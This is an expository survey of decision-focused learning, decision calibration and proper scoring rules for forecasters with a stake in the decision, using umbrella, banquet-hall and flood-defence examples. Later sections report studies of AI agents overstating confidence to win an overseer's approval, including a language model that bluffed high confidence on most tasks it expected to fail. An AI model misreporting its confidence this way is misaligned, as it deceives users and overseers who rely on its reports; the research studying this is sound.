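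Elmachtoub and Grigas also show that predictions can fit the data badly and still lead to good decisions. Their example has 20 data points, with the costs of two roads following curves as a single input varies from 0 to 2. They fit a straight line to each road's costs and choose the road with the lower predicted cost. The least-squares lines stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, which leads to the wrong choice for a range of inputs. The lines fitted with the SPO loss look nothing like the data but lead to the right choice every time. Any two lines that cross between 0.8 and 0.9 do equally well, as long as the cheaper road has the lower line on each side of the crossing. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest adding some squared error to the SPO loss to avoid such fits.

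### Decision calibration

People also use forecasts to estimate the losses from their decisions, and a forecast can lead to the right decision but the wrong estimate. For example, the commuter loses 3 by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting wet. If a model reported a 29% chance of rain whenever she should leave the umbrella at home, she would choose correctly but expect to lose 2.9, even if it almost never rained on those days.

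A forecast is *decision-calibrated* for a set of cost functions and a set of decision rules if, for every combination of the two, the average cost it predicts for following the rule equals the true average cost. Tang and colleagues give this definition and credit the idea to Zhao and colleagues in 2021.

Suppose the set includes the rule of always taking the action with the lowest predicted loss. No other rule in the set has a lower predicted average loss, and each rule's true average loss equals its predicted average loss. So a decision maker who trusts the forecast and follows this rule does at least as well on average as with any other rule in the set.

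Decision calibration is much weaker than honesty. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50% on half the days and 90% on the other half, and a forecast swaps the two figures. The forecast is still decision-calibrated for the commuter, because she carries her umbrella every day, as she should, and it gives her the right average loss from going without it, which is 7.

Suppose a host uses the same forecast to decide whether to hold parties indoors. Moving indoors costs 8 and a party in the rain costs 10, so the host moves when the reported chance is above 80%. Because the figures are swapped, the host moves on the wrong days and pays 8.5 on average. A host who knew about the swap would pay 6.5. Gopalan and Hu describe a measure of this difference called the calibration fixed decision loss, which is what a decision maker loses by trusting the predictions instead of making the best possible use of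 them. It is 2 for the host and 0 for the commuter. The calibration decision loss is the worst case of this measure over all decision problems with bounded payoffs.

Decision calibration doesn't require training on decision losses. Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that adjusts any existing predictor until it is approximately decision-calibrated for people who follow a smoothed decision rule, without increasing its squared error. The adjustment also takes far less work than full calibration when the outcome has many dimensions, because full calibration requires checking every possible prediction separately.

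### Experiments on both accuracy and cost

Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, measured what decision losses do to the accuracy of forecasts as well as to decisions. Their models forecast by generating many possible outcomes, as some leading weather models do. The decision maker takes the action with the lowest average cost across these samples. The training loss is

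(1 − w) × energy score + w × decision cost

The energy score is a strictly proper loss for whole distributions. Adding it makes the sum strictly proper for any w below 1, as the Brier term did with the commuter's costs, ignoring a small bias from limited samples. The experiments test how real, imperfect models distribute their errors.

The first task was artificial, so that the true distribution was known. Outcomes clustered around either 0 or 2.5, and the decision maker could pay for protection against the higher cluster. With 1,600 training examples, models trained on the energy score alone gave the higher cluster too little probability. Increasing w corrected much of this error and slightly improved the energy score too. But at w = 1, when the loss no longer included the energy score, the forecasts degenerated to extreme values, although the chosen actions were still about right.

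In the second task, a North Sea wind farm had to commit to an output level six hours ahead and paid a penalty for falling short. The costliest mistakes involved very strong winds, when turbines shut down for safety. The third task was to decide a day ahead how much to protect against frost in Berlin. The table compares the main results with those from training on the energy score alone. The wind results are for a diffusion model with the middle of three penalties, and the frost results are for a simpler generative model.

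| Test cases | Energy score | Decision cost | Decision miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, all cases | Better | About the same | Better |
| Wind, observed speed above 20 m/s, w = 0.9 | 12% better | 11% better | 22% better |
| Frost, all cases, w = 0.3 to 0.5 | Worse | About the same | Up to about 15% better |

The strong-wind figures cover 105 cases chosen because the wind turned out to be strong, so a model that always predicted strong wind would also do well on them. The energy score for all cases is better evidence that the diffusion model's forecasts improved. The simpler model's energy score on the wind task got worse as w rose, and with the largest penalty the model exaggerated wind speeds near the shutdown threshold.

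The gains in decision calibration are also hard to interpret. Raeth and Ludwig define it by comparing average costs, but they measure it by averaging the absolute gap between predicted and actual cost in each case, which also counts chance variation in outcomes as error. Suppose the commuter's forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 20%. If it reports 20%, the predicted cost of leaving the umbrella at home is 2. The actual cost is 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected gap is 3.2. If it reports 0%, the expected gap is 2. The measure can therefore reward overconfidence, and some of the frost forecasts did become too narrow around the freezing point when w was above 0.5.

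In *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, Mukherjee and Panda (2026) found a different problem in price forecasts for a battery on the Indian electricity market. The battery buys power when it is cheap, sells when it is expensive, and ends each day with the charge it started with. If every price rose by the same amount, the best schedule would hardly change, because the higher cost of buying would nearly cancel the higher income from selling. The overall price level matters only because 15% of the energy is lost in storage. A decision loss therefore does little to correct forecasts that are too high or too low all day.

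In their data, SPO+ favoured forecasts that were too high. Its gradient compares the best schedule in hindsight with the best schedule for the actual prices plus twice the forecast error. The doubled error makes price swings look larger, so the second schedule trades too much. Raising all the forecast prices counters this by making trading less attractive. For a simple regression forecast, the average SPO+ loss was lowest after adding 573 rupees per megawatt-hour to every price, but this lowered the loss by less than 20 rupees a day, out of about 5,500.

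The trained models were off by far more. One variant's forecasts were 2,449 rupees too high on average in the first year, when prices could not exceed 12,000. Most of this error came from incomplete training rather than misreporting. The training loss included a squared-error term, which reduced the best upward shift to about 34 rupees, and raising the number of steps at each update from 150 to 5,000 cut the error to 427 rupees.

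### When the model cannot represent the truth

The main argument for decision losses is that they help when a model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true relationship however much data it gets. A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere. Minimizing squared error keeps the line close to most of the data, even if that leads to choosing the wrong road near the point where the costs cross. Minimizing a decision loss gets the crossing right, even if that leads to large errors elsewhere. In the shortest-path experiments by Elmachtoub and Grigas, the advantage of SPO+ generally grew as the model became more misspecified. When the true relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained on SPO+ beat random forests, a much more flexible method.

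Such a model cannot be honest in the sense of reporting the true conditional probability. Training it on the Brier score would also give wrong probabilities, but with the errors in different places. If the forecast serves a single known decision, it makes sense to put the errors where they harm that decision least.

The argument weakens when the model can represent the truth. Liu explains that the decision loss then ignores useful information. A travel time of 50 minutes instead of 40 provides information about traffic, but it doesn't affect the loss if the driver should have taken the other road in either case. Liu cites several theoretical papers in which models trained for accuracy learn faster in this situation.

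More data can also remove the advantage of decision-aware training. Raeth and Ludwig repeated their artificial task with between 400 and 12,800 training examples. The improvements in decision cost and calibration shrank as the data grew and were gone at 12,800 examples, although the chosen actions stayed slightly closer to the best ones. The benefit with small samples need not contradict Liu's point, because these models also kept the energy score in their loss and so could still learn from outcomes that didn't affect the decision.

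The battery study is a harder test because it compares decision-focused models with several good statistical forecasts. Mukherjee and Panda measured the profit lost by using each forecast instead of knowing all prices in advance. The results below are per megawatt of battery capacity, over 1,158 days that they had not used for tuning.

| Forecast | Profit lost per year (thousand rupees) |
|---|---|
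| Average of three statistical forecasts | 243 |
| LASSO regression, a statistical method | 271 |
| Best decision-focused model, a neural network | 290 |
| Linear models trained on SPO+ | 309 to 314 |
| Simple regression | 317 |

The linear models used the same inputs as the simple regression, so comparing them is the fairest test of the two kinds of training, and it shows no clear difference. The neural network beat the regression, but averaging three accurate forecasts did better still. Training the network for longer made it worse, apparently because it overfitted the decision loss. Mukherjee and Panda chose the average after exploring the same data, which may make it look better than it is. On 53 later days the simple regression did best, and none of the five decision-focused models beat the average. The gap between the average and the neural network was only about 0.7% of the profit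 possible with perfect foresight.

*Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) combines the two approaches. The decision gradient is weak and noisy while predictions are still poor, so training begins by moving the model in a direction halfway between the gradients of the two losses, then shifts towards the decision loss.

### Using the forecast for another decision

A model trained for one decision is fitted to that decision's costs. Raeth and Ludwig note that their method needs a separate model for each decision maker. This is a serious drawback for a weather service, whose users have very different costs.

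A provider can't choose which model to offer by checking calibration alone. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, consider a place where it rains on half of all days. A forecast of 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another forecast correctly gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days. On the rest it gives 49% when the true chance is 51%, or the reverse. This second forecast is slightly miscalibrated but at least as good for every possible decision. Feng and colleagues propose comparing two predictors by the largest advantage one has over the other in any decision problem, after putting payoffs on a common scale. A provider can estimate this advantage from past predictions and outcomes without knowing what users will do with the forecasts.

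New users can protect themselves if they know how well calibrated the forecast is guaranteed to be. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) suggests considering every distribution of outcomes consistent with both the forecast and its known calibration. Weaker calibration leaves more distributions to consider. The host with the swapped forecast might know only that the average report, 70%, matches the actual frequency. Always staying outdoors would then give an average loss of 7, less than the 8.5 from trusting each report.

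Even the original user can lose profit by adjusting the forecast before acting on it. Indian electricity prices have a legal maximum, so an operator might reasonably cut any higher forecast to that maximum. Mukherjee and Panda give a simple example in which the true prices are 5 and then 10, the maximum is 10, and trading costs 4. A forecast of 7 and then 14 is too high, but an operator who acts on it still makes the right trade, buying first and selling later for a profit of 1. The forecast's SPO+ loss is zero for a battery with no energy losses. Cutting the 14 to 10 reduces the mean squared error from 10 to 2, but the predicted price difference is then only 3, so the operator doesn't trade and earns nothing.

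The same thing happened with real prices in the first year. The SPO+ model whose forecasts were too high lost 652,000 rupees of profit per megawatt with the cut and 564,000 without it. Replacing the model's average price for each day with the one from the regression reduced the loss to 493,000, with or without the cut. The regression on its own lost 445,000.

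## Forecasters also rewarded for the decision their forecast brings

The decision losses discussed so far have been the decision maker's own costs, or figures meant to match them. But a forecaster can also have an interest in what the decision maker does, and an accuracy score that doesn't account for that interest no longer guarantees honest reports. The decision maker can restore the guarantee by deducting the forecaster's benefit from its pay. Or she can accept some dishonest reports and set a higher decision threshold so that her decisions are still correct.

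### The weather forecaster and the banquet hall

In an example from Boutilier, a mayor must hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. She asks the weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor hires it.

Suppose the mayor hires the hall if the reported chance of rain is 0.6 or more. The forecaster receives the Brier score, and the kickback is worth 0.04 to him on the same scale. If he believes 0.55 and reports it, the mayor holds the ceremony in the park and he gets no kickback. If he reports 0.6, his expected score falls by 0.05² = 0.0025 and he gains 0.04. He gains by exaggerating whenever his belief is less than 0.2 below the threshold, because 0.2² = 0.04. So at every belief between 0.4 and 0.6 he will report exactly 0.6, and the mayor will hire the hall when the park would have been the better choice.

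### Deducting the stake

Let d(r) be the decision that follows report r, and b(d, x) the forecaster's benefit from decision d when the outcome is x. Boutilier calls the decision maker's payment to the forecaster a compensation rule, and shows that honesty is optimal if the payment is

C(r, x) = S(r, x) − b(d(r), x)

where S is any proper scoring rule. The forecaster receives this payment and also the benefit b(d(r), x). The two benefit terms cancel, which leaves S(r, x), so he has the same incentive to be honest as a forecaster with no stake.

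No other kind of payment works. Once the mayor has decided how she will respond to each report, the forecaster's total payoff depends only on the report and the weather, so it is itself a scoring rule. Honesty is always optimal only if that rule is proper. The payment is the total minus the forecaster's benefit from the mayor's decision, which gives the formula above.

In the example, the mayor pays the Brier score and deducts 0.04 whenever she hires the hall. The forecaster who believes the probability is 0.55 now loses 0.0025 by reporting 0.6, with no gain to offset it.

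The forecaster could instead be paid 0.04 whenever the ceremony goes to the park, to compensate him for what he loses by being honest. He would then receive 0.04 whatever he said, so he would gain nothing by either lying or telling the truth. Boutilier shows that this kind of compensation is proper but not strictly proper, and that it pays more than it needs to.

The forecaster does not have to know the mayor's threshold in advance. The mayor can publish the scoring rule and promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the venue she chooses, as long as he can check her choice afterwards. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction works less well, because a forecaster who has to guess the threshold may still find exaggerating worthwhile, even though he has less to gain from it.

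He may also refuse to take part. The Brier score is never positive, so with the deduction an honest forecaster who believes 0.6 expects to pay the mayor 0.28. If she adds a fixed fee of 0.28, no honest forecaster expects to pay her, but the fee may still be too small. Suppose he believes 0.5 and expects her to hire the hall if he says nothing. He would get 0.04 by staying silent, but expects only 0.28 − 0.25 = 0.03 from reporting honestly. A fee of 0.29 makes him willing to report, no matter what he expects her to do without his forecast.

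These payments are small when the forecaster has little at stake or his interests match the mayor's. Boutilier therefore advises decision makers to consult such forecasters, or employees they can require to report.

### When the decision maker knows the stake only roughly

To make the deduction, the mayor must know what the kickback is worth to the forecaster. In the later version of the paper, Boutilier argues that decision makers usually have a rough idea of this. For example, a strategy chief who asks a division head to forecast demand for a new product will know something about what the division would gain from developing it.

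Suppose she knows each of the forecaster's benefits to within a range of width δ and deducts some figure from that range. She may deduct up to δ too little for the decision that a misreport would bring about, and up to δ too much for the decision that an honest report would. Changing the decision can therefore gain him at most 2δ. If she always deducts the figure at the same point in each range, such as the lowest, the limit is δ. Under the Brier score, a misreport worsens his expected score by the square of its distance from his belief, so his best report is at most √(2δ) from his belief, or √δ if she deducts consistently. To halve this limit, she has to know the benefits four times as precisely.

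For example, suppose the mayor thinks the kickback is worth between 0.035 and 0.045, and deducts 0.04. If it is worth 0.045, the forecaster still gains 0.005 when she hires the hall, so he will exaggerate the chance of rain when his belief is up to 0.07 below the threshold. If it is worth 0.035, she deducts too much, and he will understate the chance when his belief is up to 0.07 above the threshold. Neither error harms her much, because a misreport matters only if it changes the venue. This happens only when his belief is near 0.6, where she is almost indifferent between the two venues.

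Because only beliefs near the threshold matter, Boutilier recommends a score that penalises misreports most heavily there. The mayor could do this with a side bet. Whenever the report is 0.6 or more, the forecaster gains 0.04 if it rains and loses 0.06 if it stays dry. The bet breaks even on average at a belief of 0.6 and loses money below it, so a forecaster who believes 0.55 but reports 0.6 now loses an extra 0.005 on average. If the mayor has deducted 0.005 too little, the bet narrows the range of beliefs at which the forecaster exaggerates, from a width of 0.07 to about 0.04.

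The side bet amounts to a small share of what the mayor gains or loses by hiring the hall. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) similarly adds a small proper score to the decision maker's utility.

With several forecasters, the deductions become expensive. Boutilier considers a market in which each forecaster revises the previous forecast and pays the score due to the person who made it, so the organiser normally pays only the last forecaster. When the forecasters have stakes in the decision, the organiser's subsidy apparently must grow in proportion to their number, even if their stakes are identical.

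Making the stake known can sometimes replace payment. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2011) studies a prediction market, where traders bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast. If everyone knows that one trader has an outside interest, there is often an equilibrium in which the price still reflects all the traders' information, because that trader makes a costly move to earn the others' trust. The price no longer reflects all their information if the others are unsure whether the interest exists and it could be large. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) presents a procedure for groups whose members both forecast and vote. The forecasts are close to honest when each member's stake is a small share of the total.

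### Why the best approval rule makes reports dishonest

Often the decision maker can't change the forecaster's rewards. Lovén and Tarkoma study this case, mainly with AI systems in mind. An AI agent states how confident it is that a proposed action will succeed, and an overseer decides whether to let it act without human review. The agent's training has rewarded both accuracy and getting permission. The overseer controls only the approval rule, which sets the chance of approval for each reported confidence level.

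The mayor would be in the same position if the weather service set the forecaster's pay and she couldn't change it. She wants to use the hall whenever the forecaster's belief is above 0.6 and the park whenever it is below. A threshold of 0.6 doesn't achieve this, because forecasters with beliefs of 0.4 or more will claim 0.6.

She could get honest reports only if she ignored them when deciding whether to hire the hall. If a higher report makes her at all more likely to hire it, some forecasters will exaggerate, because the score barely penalises small misreports. Lovén and Tarkoma's result implies that giving a smooth score more curvature makes the misreports smaller but does not eliminate them. Boutilier, in contrast, suggests that a decision maker who responds gradually to the report could get honest forecasts by using a score with enough curvature.

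One gradual rule does little harm to the information in the reports. Suppose the mayor hires the hall with a probability equal to the report. A forecaster who believes p then maximises

−(r − p)² + 0.04r

apart from a constant that doesn't depend on his report. The best report is p + 0.02. Every report short of certainty is too high by the same 0.02, and anyone who knows this can subtract it and recover the belief. Lovén and Tarkoma show that under the Brier score any straight-line rule shifts all such reports equally.

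However, the mayor makes poor decisions with this rule. At a belief of 0.35 she hires the hall 37% of the time, and at 0.85 she still holds the ceremony in the park 13% of the time. A straight line can't switch sharply from park to hall at 0.6. So whenever perfect sorting is possible, the best rule for the decision maker is never a straight line, and it always leads some forecasters to misreport.

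### Raising the bar

Because the exaggeration is predictable, the mayor can allow for it. She should set the bar at the report that a forecaster with a belief of exactly 0.6 would be only just willing to make. Under the Brier score this is the r above 0.6 that solves

(r − 0.6)² = 0.04

which gives 0.8. A forecaster who believes 0.65 will exaggerate to 0.8, because this costs 0.15² = 0.0225 and brings a kickback worth 0.04. One who believes 0.55 would have to pay 0.25² = 0.0625, so he reports honestly and the ceremony goes to the park. Forecasters with beliefs above 0.8 clear the bar without exaggerating.

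The table shows each forecaster's best report and the resulting venue.

| Belief | Bar at 0.6 | Bar at 0.8 | Chance of the hall equal to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35, park | 0.35, park | 0.37, hall 37% of the time |
| 0.55 | 0.60, hall (wrong) | 0.55, park | 0.57, hall 57% of the time |
| 0.65 | 0.65, hall | 0.80, hall | 0.67, hall 67% of the time |
| 0.75 | 0.75, hall | 0.80, hall | 0.77, hall 77% of the time |
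| 0.85 | 0.85, hall | 0.85, hall | 0.87, hall 87% of the time |

With the bar at 0.8, the mayor makes the same decisions as she would if she knew what the forecaster really believed. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every strictly proper score, provided the kickback is not too large. The mayor doesn't need to know how common each belief is, because the bar depends only on her break-even probability, the score and the size of the kickback.

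She needs to know the last two accurately. If the kickback is actually worth 0.01, a bar of 0.8 is too high, and she will wrongly choose the park when the forecaster's belief is between 0.6 and 0.7. If it is worth 0.09, the bar is too low, and she will wrongly hire the hall when the belief is between 0.5 and 0.6. Under the log score, with a kickback again worth 0.04 on the scale of the score, the right bar is about 0.73. She therefore needs the same knowledge of the forecaster's stake to set the raised bar as for the deduction.

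Sometimes the kickback is too large for any bar to work. Under the Brier score, exaggerating from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.16 to the expected penalty, so if the kickback is worth more than that, some forecasters with beliefs below 0.6 will claim certainty. The mayor can still separate them from forecasters with beliefs above 0.6 by making the kickback uncertain. If it is worth 0.32, she could hire the hall half the time after a report of 1 and never otherwise. Only forecasters with beliefs above 0.6 would then claim certainty, but half the time the ceremony would still be held in the park. Under the log score, no kickback is too large for a bar to work, because falsely claiming certainty carries an infinite expected penalty.

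Instead of a sudden jump at the bar, the mayor could raise the chance of hiring the hall in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.7 to 1 at a report of 0.8, and keep it at 1 above that. Forecasters with beliefs on either side of 0.6 would make the same reports as before. The line's slope of 10 is the lowest that sorts everyone correctly in this example. If the slope is any lower, forecasters with beliefs just above 0.6 stop short of 0.8, and she sometimes chooses the park when she shouldn't. When the slope is only slightly too low, her loss grows with the cube of the shortfall, because few forecasters stop short, they lose only a small chance of the hall, and the two venues are almost equally good for her at their beliefs.

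### Correct decisions without honest reports

With the raised bar, the mayor makes the right decisions, but a report of 0.8 can come from any belief between 0.6 and 0.8, so no correction can recover the forecaster's belief. Suppose a tent rental company uses the same forecast and prepares its stock when the chance of rain is above 0.7. It will prepare unnecessarily whenever the forecaster's belief is between 0.6 and 0.7. Under the straight-line rule, the company could subtract 0.02 from the report to recover the belief and decide correctly, but the mayor often chose the wrong venue.

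Lovén and Tarkoma therefore distinguish uses that need only the right decision from uses that need an accurate number. The inflation is harmless if an overseer uses an agent's confidence only to grant or refuse permission, but it does harm if a clinician reads the number as a patient's risk or an insurer uses it to set a premium. Averaging many reports doesn't remove the inflation they share.

Lovén and Tarkoma show that if the decision maker could also set payments, honesty would require a charge on approval exactly equal to its value to the forecaster, the same deduction Boutilier derived. This deduction gives both correct decisions and honest reports, but it would not improve her decisions where raising the approval threshold already works. The case for paying for honest reports therefore depends on whether anyone needs the forecast for something other than this decision.

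An overseer can't fine an AI agent that has no money and whose rewards come from earlier training. But whoever controls the training can reduce the reward for approval relative to the reward for accuracy. Reducing the reward for approval from 0.04 to 0.01 would lower the bar from 0.8 to 0.7 and halve the range of beliefs that the reports conceal.

The model assumes that every report gets a score, even those that don't win approval. This is reasonable for rain, which can be observed no matter where the ceremony is held. But if an overseer refuses to let an agent act, we may never find out whether the action would have succeeded.

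### When only reputation discourages exaggeration

A user who hires an AI agent may have no accuracy score to rely on. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do each of two tasks herself or pay an agent to try it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other. It earns the same fee whether it succeeds or fails. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees. The user doesn't know which kind she has, or how often its chance of success is high. If she does a task herself, she doesn't learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

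Strategic agents cannot all be honest in equilibrium. If they were, the user would blame any failure after a confident report on bad luck. An agent could then claim high confidence in a task it expected to fail, collect the fee and keep its reputation. On the last task, with no future business to protect, every strategic agent claims high confidence if that will get it hired.

On the first task, the agent weighs the current fee against the risk of losing the second one. Suppose the user hires only after a confident report, and would still do so if she knew that every strategic agent bluffed. If the agent would keep her trust even after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If it would keep her trust after a success but not after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task when it values the current fee more than the next fee multiplied by the chance of failing. If it would lose her trust even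 after a success, it bluffs on every hard task when it values the current fee more than the next one. In the last two cases, an agent too patient to meet the condition still bluffs on some hard tasks.

This bluffing is safer when the user expects more agents to be honest, because she then more readily blames a failure on bad luck. In the middle case, a patient agent therefore bluffs more often when the user has more faith in agents' honesty. Making the agent even more patient doesn't reduce its bluffing and only changes how often the user forgives a failure.

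Under-reporting pays only in the odd case where the user takes a report of low confidence as at least as good a sign as one of high confidence. Honest agents make this less likely, because they report high confidence whenever their chance of success is high. For the user to read the reports this way, a strategic agent must be more likely to claim high confidence on a hard task than on an easy one. The difference in probability must be at least h/(1 − h), where h is the share of agents the user believes to be honest. If h is a third, the difference must be at least a half. If h is more than a half, the difference would have to exceed one, which is impossible. Under-reporting on easy tasks therefore always comes with over-reporting on hard ones.

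Arghal and colleagues also used a language model as the agent and told it its true chance of success, so that it could not misjudge its own ability. It bluffed, claiming high confidence, on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and almost never understated its chances on the others. In cases where the theory predicts that a strategic agent will always bluff, the model did so 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how willing the user was to hire it.

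In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. It overstated that chance by an average of 0.096 when asked directly and 0.192 inside the game. The game also narrowed the gap between its average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones from 0.285 to 0.139, making its confidence less useful for telling them apart.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the reports from the first test at face value would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of that loss comes from missing information, so even a user who knew exactly how the model misreported could not recover that part. The mayor could sort forecasters perfectly despite their exaggeration because larger lies were penalized more for inaccuracy, so forecasters on either side of 0.6 behaved differently. Without a score,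 an agent with a poor chance of success can send the same report as one with a good chance without an immediate penalty.

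## Forecasts that choose which action is observed

The mayor could check the rain forecast whichever venue she chose. A town choosing between flood defences can check only the forecast for the defence it chooses, because whether it floods depends on that choice. If the town scores its forecaster on that forecast alone, the forecaster can gain by misleading the town into rejecting the better option, even when she has no other stake in the decision.

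### One forecast for each action

When people act on a forecast and their action changes the outcome, it may be impossible to give a single correct probability for that outcome. Suppose health officials order social distancing whenever the reported chance of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents an outbreak that would otherwise be certain. Any report above one half is then wrong because the officials act on it, and any other report is wrong because they don't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* uses this example to argue for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if someone takes a particular action. In this example, the correct conditional forecasts are 0 with distancing and 1 without it, whatever anyone predicts.

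Suppose the hydrologist believes that an embankment has a 50% chance of keeping the town dry this winter, and that dredging the river has a 25% chance. The town asks her for both figures and follows the max rule, taking the measure with the higher reported chance. It then scores only her forecast for that measure, since it can't check the other. The probabilities come from a 2010 example by Othman and Sandholm, which Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*. The table compares the honest report with a misreport.

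| Report for embankment | Report for dredging | Measure taken | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Embankment | −0.693 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Dredging | −0.562 | −0.19 |

Changing the base of the logarithm or adding a constant to every score doesn't change which report has the higher expected log score. With base-10 logarithms and 1 added to every score, the expected score is about 0.70 for the honest report and 0.756 for the misreport.

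The hydrologist raises her expected score by understating the embankment's chance of success, but she also halves the town's chance of staying dry. Nobody will detect the misreport, because the town never builds the embankment that would test her figure of 0.2, and her forecast for dredging is honest. If she did the same in a hundred similar towns, about a quarter of them would stay dry, as she forecast, and her record would look perfectly calibrated.

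### Steering towards predictable actions

The hydrologist gains because an honest forecaster's expected score, G, is higher for events that are easier to predict. Dredging will probably fail, so its outcome is easier to predict than that of the embankment, which is as likely to succeed as to fail.

Understating the embankment's chance carries no penalty because the town never scores that forecast. Overstating dredging's chance would not work as well, because she would have to report at least 0.5 for dredging and the town would score that report. The penalty for the exaggeration would cancel her gain from the easier forecast.

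Under any strictly proper score that treats success and failure alike, she gains by misreporting whenever the two chances add up to less than 1, because the worse measure's chance is then further from one half and its result is easier to predict. When they add up to more than 1, the better measure's result is easier to predict, so she has no reason to mislead the town.

This can make her advice worthless. Suppose the two chances vary independently from town to town, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With honest forecasts, the towns would stay dry two-thirds of the time on average. If the forecaster steers, they take the better measure when the chances add up to more than 1 and the worse one otherwise. They then stay dry half the time on average, the same as if they had chosen by coin toss.

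*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that the distortion can be larger when there are many possible outcomes. In its example, an expert recommends an action and forecasts the outcome of that action only. The score is a version of the Brier score, equal to twice the probability reported for the actual outcome minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. The best action leads to each of m outcomes with equal probability, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. An honest forecast scores 1/m for the best action and 1 for the bad one. With ten outcomes, the expert can therefore score ten times as much by recommending the bad action and forecasting its outcome honestly.

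If the town does not use the max rule, the hydrologist may also misreport the forecast that the town checks. Suppose dredging is cheaper, so the town dredges if the reported chance of success is at least 0.3 and builds the embankment otherwise. The hydrologist will raise her forecast for dredging from 0.25 to 0.3. Under the Brier score, the misreport adds 0.0025 to her expected loss, but being scored on dredging, which is easier to forecast, lowers it by 0.0625. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that, apart from trivial cases, no ordinary score for the chosen action's forecast guarantees honesty about that action under every decision rule.

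### Why honesty about every action is out of reach

No payment can make honesty about both measures strictly best if the town's decision rule is deterministic, meaning that each report leads to one definite action. This is true even if the payment also depends on the forecast for the rejected measure.

Suppose Anna believes the embankment has a 0.5 chance of working and dredging has a 0.25 chance, while Ben believes the chances are 0.5 and 0.1. If both report honestly, the town builds the embankment whichever of them it consults. Let x be the average payment for Anna's report and y the average payment for Ben's when the embankment has a 0.5 chance of working. Anna and Ben agree about that chance, so they also agree about x and y. A strictly proper score would have to make Anna prefer her own report, which requires x to be greater than y, and also make Ben prefer his, which requires y to be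 greater than x.

Every deterministic rule produces a pair like Anna and Ben. Suppose each measure's chance can be low, medium or high, which gives nine combinations. To avoid such a pair, the rule could build the embankment for at most three combinations, one for each chance the embankment might have, and dredge for at most three others. That leaves three combinations without an action. A similar count works with more than two measures.

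Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, credit this result to Othman and Sandholm and extend it to rules that choose at random among only some of the actions. No strictly proper score exists if someone can change the forecasts for the excluded actions without changing the probabilities of choosing the others. A strictly proper score does exist when every action always has some chance of being chosen.

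The impossibility does little harm by itself, since a wrong figure for the defence a town rejected doesn't matter much if the town has built the best one.

### Honesty about the chosen action only

Chen and Kash define a weaker standard, quasi-strict properness, by two conditions. No misreport can score higher on average than an honest report, and a report that is wrong about an action it might lead to must score strictly lower on average. The forecaster can still lie about the rejected actions, but doing so doesn't raise her average score.

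Chen and Kash worded the definition to allow for ties. Suppose the hydrologist believes that both measures have a 50% chance, but reports 0.4 for the embankment. The town dredges, and she expects the same score as she would from an honest report. This is consistent with quasi-strict properness, because her forecast for dredging is right and the town is no worse off.

The Brier and log scores do not meet even this standard under the max rule, because the hydrologist gains by understating the embankment's chance. Othman and Sandholm showed that no symmetric score meets it. A score is symmetric if the payment stays the same when the labels "success" and "failure" are swapped in both the report and the outcome.

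The proof uses the curve G. Under the max rule, G must never fall as the chance of success rises, or the forecaster would steer the town towards a less promising measure. But symmetry makes G the same at 0.25 and 0.75, so G must be flat between them. The same is true of every pair of chances that sum to 1, such as 0.01 and 0.99, so G is flat everywhere. Where G is flat, all reports have the same expected score, and the forecaster has no reason to be honest even about the measure the town takes. A payment that also depends on the rejected forecasts doesn't help. For honesty to be optimal for both Anna and Ben, x and y must be equal, so an honest forecaster's expected payment depends only on her belief about the chosen measure.

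A symmetric score does suit a decision maker who takes the action whose chance of success is farthest from 0.5. Chen and Kash call this rule "strange" and show that a score with G(p) = (p − 0.5)² is quasi-strictly proper for it. This score is the Brier score plus 0.25, so paying the hydrologist by the Brier score gives her the right incentives if the town wants the most predictable winter, wet or dry.

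With only two outcomes, a town that wants to stay dry can easily give up symmetry. Adding 1 to the Brier score whenever the town stays dry makes G rise with the chance of staying dry, which fixes the problem in the example. With many outcomes, adjusting the score this way requires the decision maker to state how good each one is. Hudson wants to keep symmetry because people find it notoriously hard to specify their values for an AI system.

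Another way to remove the advantage of predictable actions is to take the same action several times and subtract the part of the error that is due to chance. Suppose a hospital gives a treatment to n similar patients, a share s of them recover, and the forecast was r. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes the penalty

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

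If the true chance of recovery is p, the average penalty is exactly (p − r)², even with only two patients. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of zero for every treatment, so steering the hospital towards a predictable one neither helps nor hurts her. The hospital must therefore hope that she recommends the best treatment. The method also needs at least two outcomes of the same action, so a town that can build only one embankment can't use it.

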